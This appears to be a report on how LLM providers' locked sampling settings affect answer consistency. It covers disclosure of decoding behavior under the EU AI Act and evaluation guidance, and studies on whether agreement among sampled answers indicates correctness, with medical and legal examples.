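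OpenAI goes further by telling developers to leave out both temperature and requests for token probabilities when a GPT-6 model is reasoning. A deployer who can't choose the sampling settings or see the probabilities has to estimate uncertainty by sampling repeatedly at the default settings and counting how often each answer appears.

### The developers' complaint

The fullest objection is an anonymous open letter to Google on its developer forum, *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*. The letter favors low temperatures for customer service, code and data extraction, and higher ones for marketing copy and game dialogue. It also argues that researchers can't reproduce a study if a provider keeps the sampling settings locked and undisclosed. It asks Google to give three to six months' notice of such changes and to let verified or paying customers have full control.

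Parts of the letter are wrong. It describes Gemini as the only major service without control over sampling, and its comparison table lists Claude Opus 4.8 as offering full control, although Anthropic had removed the settings one version earlier. The table also lists DeepSeek V4 as offering full control, and the mistake about Claude is a reason to check that entry. The letter also wrongly treats temperature 0 as a guarantee of reproducible output.

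The complaint about notice is more convincing. A company shouldn't have to redesign how it keeps answers consistent when it swaps one model name for another. Anthropic's customers had the same problem. A developer who moved to Opus 4.7 wrote in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that there were "more gotchas than the announcement implied".

Apart from its documentation, Google's answer appears in the forum thread only secondhand. One commenter says that a Google developer told people on X to write better prompts, and calls the suggestion absurd. The commenter was moving to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that still lets users set temperature and top-p. Switching may be the simplest solution for some deployers, but they would be choosing a model partly for its settings and might have to accept a less capable one.

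Those who stay can recover some consistency by sampling several answers and returning the most common one. This works well when one answer is much more likely than the others, but poorly when the probabilities are close. If the model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two people who ask the same question get different answers 18% of the time. Giving each of them the majority of five samples lowers that to under 2%. With a 60/40 split, even a majority of 15 samples only lowers the rate of disagreement from 48% to 34%, and it takes about 15 times the computation. Greedy decoding would bring the rate close to zero with a single answer.

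One advantage of a locked temperature for users is that a deployer can't make an uncertain model look certain by turning the temperature down, so someone who asks twice has a fair chance of noticing the uncertainty. But the deployer can still store the first answer to each question and return it to everyone who asks the same question. Users would then see perfect consistency, even if the model gives that answer only 40% of the time.

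## The case for disclosing decoding behavior

Users can't know that a deployer is reusing stored answers unless the deployer tells them. Supporters of disclosure would let deployers and providers choose their own decoding settings, as long as they disclose how the resulting system behaves. A bank could use greedy decoding and a hospital could sample ten answers, but each would have to report how much its answers vary and when the model behind them changes.

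Disclosure burdens companies less than a rule that dictates the output, but it relies more on the people who receive the information, and some of them can do much more with it than others.

### What to disclose, and to whom

Disclosure could cover the decoding settings, changes to the model or to how the provider runs it, or the measured variation in answers to repeated questions.

Auditors need the decoding settings because they can't replay a past decision without them. They also need the exact model version and the answers from repeated runs, not just a summary. If a clinic reports that its system's advice never changed, an auditor should be able to check whether the clinic counted "see a doctor today" and "see a doctor this week" as the same advice.

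Notice of changes is the most valuable information for deployers. If a clinic tests a system in March and the provider replaces the model in June, the March results no longer describe what patients get. Early notice would give the clinic time to repeat its tests. Deployers also need to know which settings the provider actually applies, since some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it.

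Most end users can't act on a top-p value. Measured variation is worth showing to patients, though, because a patient who learns that the system gave different advice on some runs can ask a nurse. Telling users about a new model helps mainly when they compare answers over time. If a system advises a tenant in May to appeal an eviction and in July not to, a change of model in June could explain the difference, even if neither model's answers vary much from run to run.

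| | Auditors | Deployers | End users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding settings | Full record for each decision | Settings in force, including any the provider ignores | Rarely useful |
| Changes of model or serving | Dated log | Notice in advance, with time to retest | Short notice if they have an open case |
| Measured variation | All repeated answers and the counting rule | Rates for each type of case | One plain sentence about their own question |

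### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide on loans or jobs and some that are part of medical devices. It calls the company that puts such a system on the market the "provider" and the organization that uses it the "deployer". If a software company builds a triage tool on a rented model and a clinic uses it, the software company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer.

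According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the software company must give the clinic instructions that state the tool's level of accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where applicable, the instructions must also help the clinic interpret the output. The article does not mention temperature, sampling or repeated runs. A company could reasonably treat decoding settings as a circumstance that affects accuracy, but it could also leave them out and argue that it had complied.

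Article 13's rule on changes also has a gap. It covers changes that the company had already planned when it first assessed whether the tool met the Act's requirements. If the company that serves the underlying model replaces it without warning, the original instructions won't include that change. The instructions also go to the clinic rather than to its patients.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", but it doesn't mention decoding.

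Consistent performance is also different from consistent answers. Suppose a triage tool chooses between two recommendations and is right 90% of the time on every case. Its accuracy is steady, but two patients who describe the same symptoms in the same words will get different recommendations 18% of the time. A tool with fixed output could instead give every such pair the same advice but become less accurate after an update.

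Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and "inconsistencies". Conflicting answers to the same question arguably count as inconsistencies, but the article doesn't define the word. Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, urges companies to communicate expected performance clearly and without misleading statements. A company that wrote "temperature 0, so the advice never changes" would fall short of that, because server load can change the output even at that setting.

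None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets a start date of December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

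Technical standards could fill in what the articles leave out, for example by requiring repeated runs. Companies that follow the EU's harmonized standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. A company preparing for December 2027 therefore has no harmonized standard for measuring whether its system performs consistently.

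### What guidance on testing asks for

Guidance for people who test models is much more specific about decoding. The most detailed is *Best Practice* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for independent evaluators. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes *Best Practice* as the network's first document of this kind.

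The network tells evaluators to document and justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero. Evaluators should also run each question several times, record the number of runs, and report results with a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval.

The network also asks them to record the model version and the company that served it, because the same model may have materially different capabilities when served by different companies. A company may, for example, run buggy software or store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Such problems can be hard to spot in overall scores, so the network suggests comparing results on a small set of questions with published results before the main test.

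The guidance covers automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. A clinic could read a report that followed every recommendation and still not know how its own triage tool behaves. Some evaluators adjust prompts and settings to find the most a model can do, which is reasonable for that purpose but may produce a system that no patient ever uses. The network does advise that tests resemble real use as far as practical. For a clinic, that would mean testing the finished tool with the settings patients will get.

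The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented the draft for public comment in January 2026. The practices are voluntary, and the intended readers include deployers, developers and outside evaluators.

Researchers who study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and have evaluators report how much results vary on each task. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they object that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty.

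They argue that agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the same 30%, a company can identify those tasks and give them to people. The company can't do this with an agent that also succeeds 70% of the time but sometimes fails on every kind of task.

A second NIST document, *New Report*, introduces a statistical method that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from real tests, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid, but their results on any given question were more consistent for the table problems.

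Two models can both average 83% on a test but differ widely in how consistently they get each question right. One might always be right on 83 of 100 questions and always wrong on the rest, while the other has an 83% chance of being right on each. If the test is repeated, the first model never switches between right and wrong on a question, but the second does so on about 28% of questions.

The Princeton researchers ran each task five times. Five runs can be enough to compare models over hundreds of tasks, but they are too few to tell a patient much about one question. If a model gives its second-choice recommendation 15% of the time, there is a 44% chance that it won't appear in any of the five runs.

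### What a temperature value leaves out

The most common objection to disclosure is that the people affected wouldn't understand the numbers. A client who reads that a legal assistant runs at "temperature 0.2" might guess that this is low and therefore safe. Even an expert couldn't tell from that number alone how often the advice would change.

Suppose two models each choose between two single-token answers. The first model assigns them probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the second assigns them 99% and 1%. At a temperature of 0.2, two people who ask the same question get different answers about half the time from the first model and almost never from the second. Pinhanez and colleagues found a similar contrast between two Llama models at the same temperature. A rule requiring every AI legal assistant to use the same temperature would therefore not make them equally consistent.

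The deployer may not know the temperature either, because several providers no longer let customers set it. A clinic using one of these providers can't disclose the temperature unless the provider shares it.

Supporters of disclosure can answer all three objections by asking for measured variation instead of settings. The clinic can send the same question 20 times and count the recommendations without knowing the settings. The count also reflects the effects of server load and hidden reasoning, which a temperature value does not. Two clinics can compare their systems directly if they use the same questions and the same rule for deciding when recommendations match.

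A deployer can reduce the measured rate of variation without improving the system. If a recommendation depends on one token, and the model produces the second most likely token 15% of the time at T = 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts that to 3%. Auditors should therefore get the settings alongside the measured rate whenever the deployer knows them. Otherwise, a disclosure rule could encourage companies to hide variation.

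### A recommendation that changed in 3 of 20 repeats

Suppose the clinic's tool recommends either a same-day or a routine appointment. Staff submit one patient's description 20 times, each time in a new conversation. The tool recommends a same-day appointment 17 times and a routine one 3 times, so 15% of runs differ from its usual recommendation.

Twenty runs leave a lot of uncertainty about the true rate. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, is:

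(p + z²/2n ± z · sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.15 and n = 20, the interval is 20.6% ± 15.4 percentage points, or about 5% to 36%. The recommendation might therefore change as rarely as once in 20 runs or more often than once in three.

A suitable message would leave out the formula, give the patient both recommendations, and say what to do next: "We ran your description through this system 20 times. It recommended a same-day appointment 17 times and a routine appointment 3 times, so please ask a nurse which one you need."

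The clinic's staff could see a fuller version, with the interval, the date, the model version and any known settings. It should also explain what the 15% means, because "changes 15% of the time" is ambiguous. The tool departs from its usual recommendation in 15% of runs, but two separate runs give different recommendations about 26% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), since either one could be the exception. The 26% figure is the relevant one for how likely two patients are to get different advice.

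A more precise claim takes many more runs. The table shows the interval if the observed rate stays at 15%.

| Repeats of the question | Runs with the less common recommendation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 5% to 36% |
| 100 | 15 | 9% to 23% |
| 200 | 30 | 11% to 21% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 13% to 17% |

A clinic that wants to be within about five percentage points therefore needs roughly 200 runs. Getting within two points takes more than 1,200.

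Claims that the advice never changes need particular care. If a tool departs from its usual recommendation 10% of the time, there is still a 12% chance that 20 runs will all give the usual one. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the clinic needs 59 runs without a change. For a rate below 1%, it needs 299. If the clinic sees no change in 20 runs, it can report that result, but it has far too little evidence to say that the advice does not change.

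Small samples also make it hard to detect the effect of an update. If the old model changed its recommendation in 3 of 20 runs and the new one does so in 6 of 20, the rate appears to have doubled, but the new model's interval, 15% to 52%, overlaps heavily with the old model's. The clinic would need about 120 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 15% to 30%.

### One patient's question or an average

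Running the tool 20 times for every patient would be expensive. It would be cheaper for the clinic to test it on a fixed set of cases whenever the model changes, then give every patient the same average figure. Testing 500 cases 20 times each, for example, takes 10,000 runs.

However, an average rate may be wrong for almost every patient. A rate of 15% could mean that every case has a 15% chance of an unusual recommendation, or that the tool is evenly split on 30% of cases and never varies on the other 70%. In the second situation, most patients would get a needless warning, and the rest would get one that is far too mild. The clinic could reduce the problem by reporting separate rates for complaints such as chest pain and rashes, if the rates differ between them.

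The intervals in the table assume that every run repeats the same question, so they also don't apply to an average across questions. If staff run 50 questions 20 times each, they have 1,000 runs but a sample of only 50 questions. When answers vary a lot for some questions and not at all for others, adding questions usually improves the estimate of the average more than adding repeats does.

An identical warning under every recommendation has the same weakness as the random hedges that Kim and colleagues tested in 2024, because patients can't use it to tell which recommendations to doubt. A count for the patient's own question at least shows where the tool's recommendations conflict, though the patient still has to understand the count.

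Existing user experiments offer only indirect evidence on that point, because Lee et al. and Swoopes et al. showed people the differing answers rather than a count. Some patients might treat "17 of 20" as a majority vote and decide not to ask a nurse. The clinic could test this by randomly giving patients the recommendation alone or with the count, then recording how many ask a nurse when the tool is right and when it is wrong.

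## Whether agreement between answers shows that they are correct

A count such as "17 of 20" helps a patient only if the recommendations a tool repeats are right more often than those it changes. The same is true for a pharmacist who sees that six of ten samples gave 5 mg, and for anyone who asks a chatbot twice and is reassured when the answers match. Reporting agreement shows people which answers to check if agreement goes with correctness, but otherwise it makes some wrong answers more convincing.

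Experiments so far suggest that disagreement between answers is a useful warning of error, but agreement is a much weaker sign that an answer is right, especially with larger models.

### Agreement compared with expressed confidence

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) gave factual questions and mathematics problems to five Qwen2.5 models, small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.8. They compared three signals: agreement among the ten answers, the confidence the model expressed, and a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity before it starts to answer. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, and the models got 28% of these right.

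The comparison uses three measures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers that get high confidence and answers that get low confidence. The Brier score combines the two by taking the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averaging it over all the answers. An answer given with 80% confidence adds 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The parts fit together like this:

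Brier score = squared calibration gap − resolution + r(1 − r)

Here r is the overall share of correct answers. Calibration alone can mislead. Suppose 28 of 100 answers are right. A signal that gives every answer 28% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is zero and its Brier score is 0.202. A second signal gives 75% to 40 answers, of which 24 are right, and 7% to the other 60, of which 4 are right. It is overconfident about the first group, so its calibration error is about 0.06, but its resolution is 0.068 and its Brier score is 0.142. The second signal is far more useful because it shows a person which 60 answers to distrust.

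The real results look much like this example:

| Signal | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst calibration error, but it had the best Brier score and twice the resolution of expressed confidence. Expressed confidence did well on calibration mainly because it stayed close to the average. The models expressed it by choosing one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted into calibrated probabilities. In 9 of the 10 combinations of model and question set, the resulting confidence never rose above 50%. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000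 responses, which was far more confidence than their accuracy justified.

A signal that separated every right answer from every wrong one would have had a resolution of 0.202 on these questions. Agreement achieved only about a third of that, and it took roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

The study also suggests that expressed confidence and agreement are largely separate cues, though the evidence is indirect. Ghosh and colleagues trained an internal probe to predict whether sampled answers would disagree. Before calibration, expressed confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with the probe's output. The paper's introduction applies this figure to agreement as well, but its appendix gives it only for the probe. Some of the weak correlation probably comes from noise in expressed confidence, since three ways of asking the same model how sure it was gave results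 that barely correlated with one another (between −0.07 and 0.25). After calibration, the correlation with the probe rose to 0.83, but mostly because both signals were lower on the harder question sets.

Other comparisons also favor agreement over expressed confidence. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and measured discrimination, which is how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones (0.5 is no better than chance). On trivia questions, discrimination was 0.79 for similarity among five sampled answers and 0.70 for expressed confidence. On questions about a supplied passage, it was 0.76 and 0.57. Expressed confidence did worst on school mathematics, where it averaged 98.8% but the model got 65% of the problems right.

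In the same tests, the probability the model gave its own answer had a discrimination of about 0.84 on both the trivia and the passage questions, and required no extra samples. The model's accuracy was higher in those runs, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that agreement is most useful when a provider doesn't return token probabilities, as is now common with reasoning models.

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's correct answers are more similar to its other answers than its wrong ones are. On average, they were on all eight datasets, which covered question answering, summarization and database queries. The researchers also tried similarity as a confidence score on three of the datasets, where its best discrimination was between 0.76 and 0.85.

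Part of this result may come from how Xiao and colleagues scored the answers. For question answering and summarization, an answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, and the main measure of similarity also counted shared words. Correct answers would therefore tend to resemble each other. The database queries avoid this problem because the researchers ran each query and checked what it returned. Discrimination for the queries was 0.76, so the link between similarity and correctness isn't just a product of the scoring.

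### How temperature changes the signal

All of these figures depend on how the researchers sampled the answers. A low temperature hides uncertainty by making the answers more alike, and a high one can make them differ even on questions the model can answer reliably.

Consider two questions with one-token answers. On the first, the model gives the right answer a probability of 95% and spreads the other 5% evenly over 1,000 unlikely tokens. On the second, it is split 60/40 between two answers. The table shows how often the leading answer comes up:

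| Temperature | Question the model knows | Question on which it is split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 69% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 57% |
| 2 | 12% | 55% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the answers to both questions look settled, and ten samples of the second would all match 84% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the answers to one question clearly agree more than the answers to the other. By 1.5 that order has reversed, because the higher temperature raises the probability of a thousand irrelevant tokens. This is an extreme case, since real tails are less even and top-p or top-k often cuts them off, but it shows how variation between samples can stop reflecting doubt between plausible answers.

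In several experiments, agreement between answers was a weaker sign of correctness at low temperatures. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy was barely better than chance at a temperature of 0.3, with a discrimination of 0.55. This rose to 0.68 at 0.7, 0.70 at 1.0 and 0.77 at 1.4. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which covers models that send instructions to other software, found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced discrimination by up to 0.09. Raising it to 1.5 increased discrimination by up to 0.04, but higher temperatures undid the gain. For models that answer questions about images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) got its best results at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.0. Taking more samples also helped, but made little difference beyond about 15.

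Similarity also separated right answers from wrong ones better when Xiao and colleagues sampled at several temperatures than when they sampled only at 0.25. Kuhn and colleagues, though, got their best result at 0.5, with an older model. No single temperature is best, but most of these results point to one around 1. That is mildly reassuring for deployers whose provider has locked the temperature at 1. Those who can choose the temperature should first check that the service applies their setting.

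The same level of agreement can therefore be stronger evidence of correctness at one temperature than at another. As a rough estimate from Pinhanez and colleagues' multiple-choice results, when at least nine out of ten answers from their small Llama model matched, the model was right about 86% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, but only about 72% of the time at 0.3. A user who saw "9 of 10 answers agree" at both settings could not tell from that figure that it was much weaker evidence at 0.3.

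One experiment doesn't fit this pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, chose a temperature of 0.7, reasoning that a lower one would understate uncertainty and a higher one would add noise. Zhao had a model solve 300 school mathematics problems step by step, sampled five continuations after each step, and checked whether disagreement among them kept falling. The model was more accurate on problems where it did, by 23 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0. The lowest temperature worked as well as any other. The direction of change in disagreement within one solution may be less sensitive to temperature than the amount of disagreement. With only 300 problems, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

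Deployers can tune the temperature on questions with known answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that this improved how well semantic entropy separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Semantic entropy also separated them better when the researchers judged the most common sampled answer than when they judged a separate greedy answer. This is another reason to show users the most common sampled answer, so that the agreement figure and the displayed answer come from the same samples.

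A deployer who can't change the temperature can create variation by rewording the question. *Inv-Entropy* introduces a method that uses paraphrases, and its discrimination stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 at all four temperatures. Its difference from semantic entropy was largest at a temperature of 0.3, where sampling alone produced too little variation to be useful.

Even with the best settings, semantic entropy in the function-calling study beat a score based on the probability of a single greedy answer by at most 0.02, and only on tasks where one of the available functions could do what the user wanted. When the token probabilities are available, that gain hardly justifies generating ten or more samples.

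### Wrong answers that repeat

Better sampling can't expose a mistake that a model makes every time. Developers of these methods know this. Lau and colleagues, for example, say that their method doesn't address wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats when it is sampled again. They took questions that a model got wrong with greedy decoding and sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the mistake a self-consistent error. They then tested how well several methods could tell errors from correct answers, using four models and two sets of questions. Semantic entropy had a discrimination score between 0.82 and 0.92 when the errors varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were self-consistent.

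Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail in the second case, because the researchers had selected those errors for their matching answers. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary, which makes them look more doubtful than the errors. The result therefore shows how badly agreement can fail on these errors, but does not measure how common they are.

The results for methods that don't use agreement are more informative. Discrimination based on token probabilities fell from 0.65–0.86 on varying errors to 0.46–0.63 on repeated ones. Tan and colleagues also asked each model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Discrimination for this self-assessment fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75. Despite this large drop, self-assessment can still contain some information about an error when the sampled answers contain none. A product that discards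 expressed confidence because agreement does better on average may lose evidence of the errors that agreement misses.

Resampling also seems to reveal a smaller share of mistakes in larger models. Tan and colleagues counted repeated and varying errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made fewer mistakes overall because varying errors became much rarer, but repeated errors, which resampling doesn't reveal, stayed about as common or increased slightly.

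Pinhanez and colleagues' figures show the same thing. At a temperature of 1.0, consistent errors made up less than a fifth of their small Llama model's mistakes, but roughly four-fifths of the 70-billion-parameter model's. The small model was right 62% of the time overall and 86% of the time when its answers strongly agreed. For the large model, accuracy rose only from 80.5% to about 83%, because its answers agreed on nearly every question. A user who gets ten matching answers from the large model therefore learns very little about whether they are correct.

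Some of these errors would vary at a higher temperature. In tests of Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more errors that looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Some remained at 1, so the low temperature wasn't the only cause. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be another, though they didn't test this. If most of a model's training documents about an event give the wrong year, the model can assign that year a high probability, and its samples will accurately reflect that probability.

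Asking a different model is more promising than asking the same one again. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, probably partly because the Llama model is five times as large and knows more. Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answer to the second and trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity. Combining this classifier with a similar one for the first model raised discrimination on repeated errors by 0.01 to 0.10. Most deployers can't read a commercial model's internal activity, but they can compare the two models' answers. The study didn't test how well that would work, and models trained on similar data may share more of their mistakes.

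#### Training that narrows the answers

Further training can also make a model's answers agree more without making them more accurate. Suppose training that rewards firm answers moves a model from a 60/40 split between two answers to 97/3 without teaching it anything new about the facts. The chance that ten samples all match rises from under 1% to 74%. A deployer would need a temperature of about 8.6 to restore the 60/40 split, and at that temperature the model would mostly produce irrelevant tokens instead of either answer.

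There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. For database queries, Xiao and colleagues found a weaker link between similarity and correctness in a model fine-tuned for the task than in one given only a few examples in its prompt. They suggest that wrong answers may vary less after fine-tuning, but the two models came from different developers, so fine-tuning may not explain the difference. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, but had to drop the comparison because the base model used essentially only two of the five confidence labels. This gap in the evidence is significant because nearly every chatbot has had extensive training of this kind.

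#### Errors caused by the question

Something in the question can also make a model less accurate while barely changing its consistency. Akimitsu added irrelevant passages to economics problems. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passages reduced accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1% but consistency only from 0.878 to 0.869.

Reading the explanations wouldn't have helped much either. With the passage, the share of responses whose reasoning matched the reference solution fell from 58% to 46%, but the final answer still followed from the reasoning shown in 85% of responses, compared with 86% without it. A user who asked again and checked whether the reasoning supported the answer would usually have found nothing wrong. The passage lowered accuracy most on the problems the models had rated easiest, by 18 points, compared with 6 points on those they had rated hardest.

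Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy (11 points) as models with no reasoning mode (14 points). They changed their answers slightly more often on the altered problems, but only by about one extra change for every 13 problems, so repeating the question would rarely have exposed the mistake.

Akimitsu requested a temperature of 0, which limits what the experiment shows about sampling. Most models repeat themselves at that setting whether or not they are right, and some services don't apply the requested setting. Sampling at a temperature of 1 might have produced more disagreement among answers to the altered problems. Still, many deployers choose temperature 0 for dependable answers, and in this test the answers stayed nearly as consistent when about an eighth of them went from right to wrong.

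#### Consistent descriptions of risk

A model can also be consistent in how it describes uncertainty and still describe it badly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on lists of 100 probability estimates for an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimates were. The researchers repeated each request ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0 to 0.9.

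GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time, so it scored a perfect 1.0 for consistency on both tasks. Calibration here measures whether stronger phrases went with higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on this measure for its likelihood phrases but only 0.37 for its uncertainty phrases, and no other model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. The models mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", however widely the estimates were spread. Telling them the likelihood and a measure of certainty directly didn't help.

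The uncertainty scores are probably too low. The method penalizes a model for leaving some of the phrases unused, but none of the lists was very spread out. The formula used to generate them kept the standard deviation to about seven percentage points or less, so it might have been reasonable for a model never to use "completely uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues instead scored the phrases against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

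Higher temperatures made most of the models less consistent and slightly better calibrated, because the models used more of the available phrases. GPT-5.4 hardly changed. A hospital that picked the most consistent setting for explaining risks to patients could therefore give slightly less accurate explanations. A patient who heard "somewhat certain" every time might also infer from the repetition that someone had judged the uncertainty carefully.

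### Right answers that vary

Disagreement can mislead too, by casting doubt on a model that is nearly always right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they got every try at every variant right in an average of 86% of the groups. Each of the five got at least one right answer in every group.

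Even a low error rate produces a lot of disagreement over several tries. If a model has a 3% chance of a random slip on every answer, four answers will all be right 89% of the time, and ten will all be right only 74% of the time. If a product sampled ten answers to each question and sent the question to a person whenever any of them disagreed, it would flag about 26% of questions, though the majority answer would be right on nearly all of them. A user who asked twice and got two different answers would almost always have received the right one, but wouldn't know which it was.

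Taking the majority answer works well for errors like these. If each answer has a 3% chance of a slip, the majority of three is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. With repeated errors, more samples only produce more copies of the mistake. Both kinds of error can occur in the same product, so a deployer that wants to use agreement needs to find out which kind is more common on its own questions.

The real errors were less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues recorded, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. A model may misread the same picture each time, and then voting wouldn't help. Some failures may also come from a variant that a model always gets wrong while answering the other three correctly. A user who repeated that variant word for word would get the same wrong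 answer each time, and would see the problem only after asking in a different way.

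## Whether fixed settings make medical and legal answers more dependable

In medicine and law, a lower temperature could make a model more dependable by keeping its recommendation the same between runs. But it might only remove differences in wording that wouldn't affect anyone's decision, or it could make a wrong recommendation appear every time.

To find out which of these happens, a study has to run the same cases at several temperatures, and few do. Most recent studies repeat each case at a single setting, often through a chat website that doesn't show the temperature. They show how much the answers vary at that setting, but not what answers a lower temperature would produce instead.

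### Differences in wording

Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, ran one of the most detailed comparisons. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on four emergency cases, running each case 250 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1. Every answer had to list three possible diagnoses, most likely first. When the notes included a physical examination, the 5,000 answers contained 371 differently worded diagnoses. Merging synonyms reduced these to 91, so much of the variation was only in wording.

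A US judge encountered this kind of variation when he asked chatbots what a phrase ordinarily means. In *United States v. Deleon*, decided in September 2024, a federal appeals court had to determine whether an armed robber had "physically restrained" a cashier he never touched, which would increase the robber's sentence. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed that earlier rulings required the increase, but The Lawyer Mag's *US 11th Circuit judge explores AI's role in interpreting multi-word legal terms* reports that he questioned whether those rulings were correct. He described his chatbot queries in a separate opinion. According to AEI, a US think tank, ChatGPT's answer roughly matched his own understanding and Claude's was similar, but Claude's answer changed when he repeated the question.

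Newsom then asked the chatbots the same question many times, in what the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024) reports as a "mini experiment". The answers varied only slightly. According to the National Law Review, he attributed the variation partly to how the models generate text and to their settings. He also found small differences unsurprising, since ordinary people wouldn't all define the phrase in identical words either. He still supported using chatbots alongside the usual tools of legal interpretation, such as dictionaries, but not in place of them.

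His critics, in a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reply that facts don't change when someone asks about them again, so answers that vary are "matters of subjective opinion, not empirical fact". This goes too far, because two surveys of how people use a phrase would also differ slightly, and both would still be evidence. The critics' stronger objections are that a chatbot's answer can depend on the tone of the question, on training text that nobody outside the company can inspect, and on feedback from a small and unrepresentative group of users. Greedy decoding would have given Newsom matching answers without fixing any of these problems. Matching definitions would show which meaning the model favors, but not whether English speakers favor it too.

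### Changes of recommendation

Early tests in medicine found variation well beyond wording. Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, had the September 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 score three sets of 10,000 simulated patients in five separate sessions. One set used the TIMI score, which adds a point for each of seven risk factors. ChatGPT weighted the factors differently in every session. Its weight for recent aspirin use, which is worth one point in the real score, ranged from −0.35 to 0.70, so in one session aspirin use counted as a sign of lower risk.

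ChatGPT's scores differed from TIMI in 45% of cases and from HEART, another standard score, in 48%. These figures compare ChatGPT with the formulas, not one session with another. In the third set, which included 44 details of each patient's history and examination, all five sessions agreed on the broad type of diagnosis for only 5% of patients. Ordinary software can add up TIMI's seven risk factors and give the same total every time, so a hospital doesn't need a language model for that.

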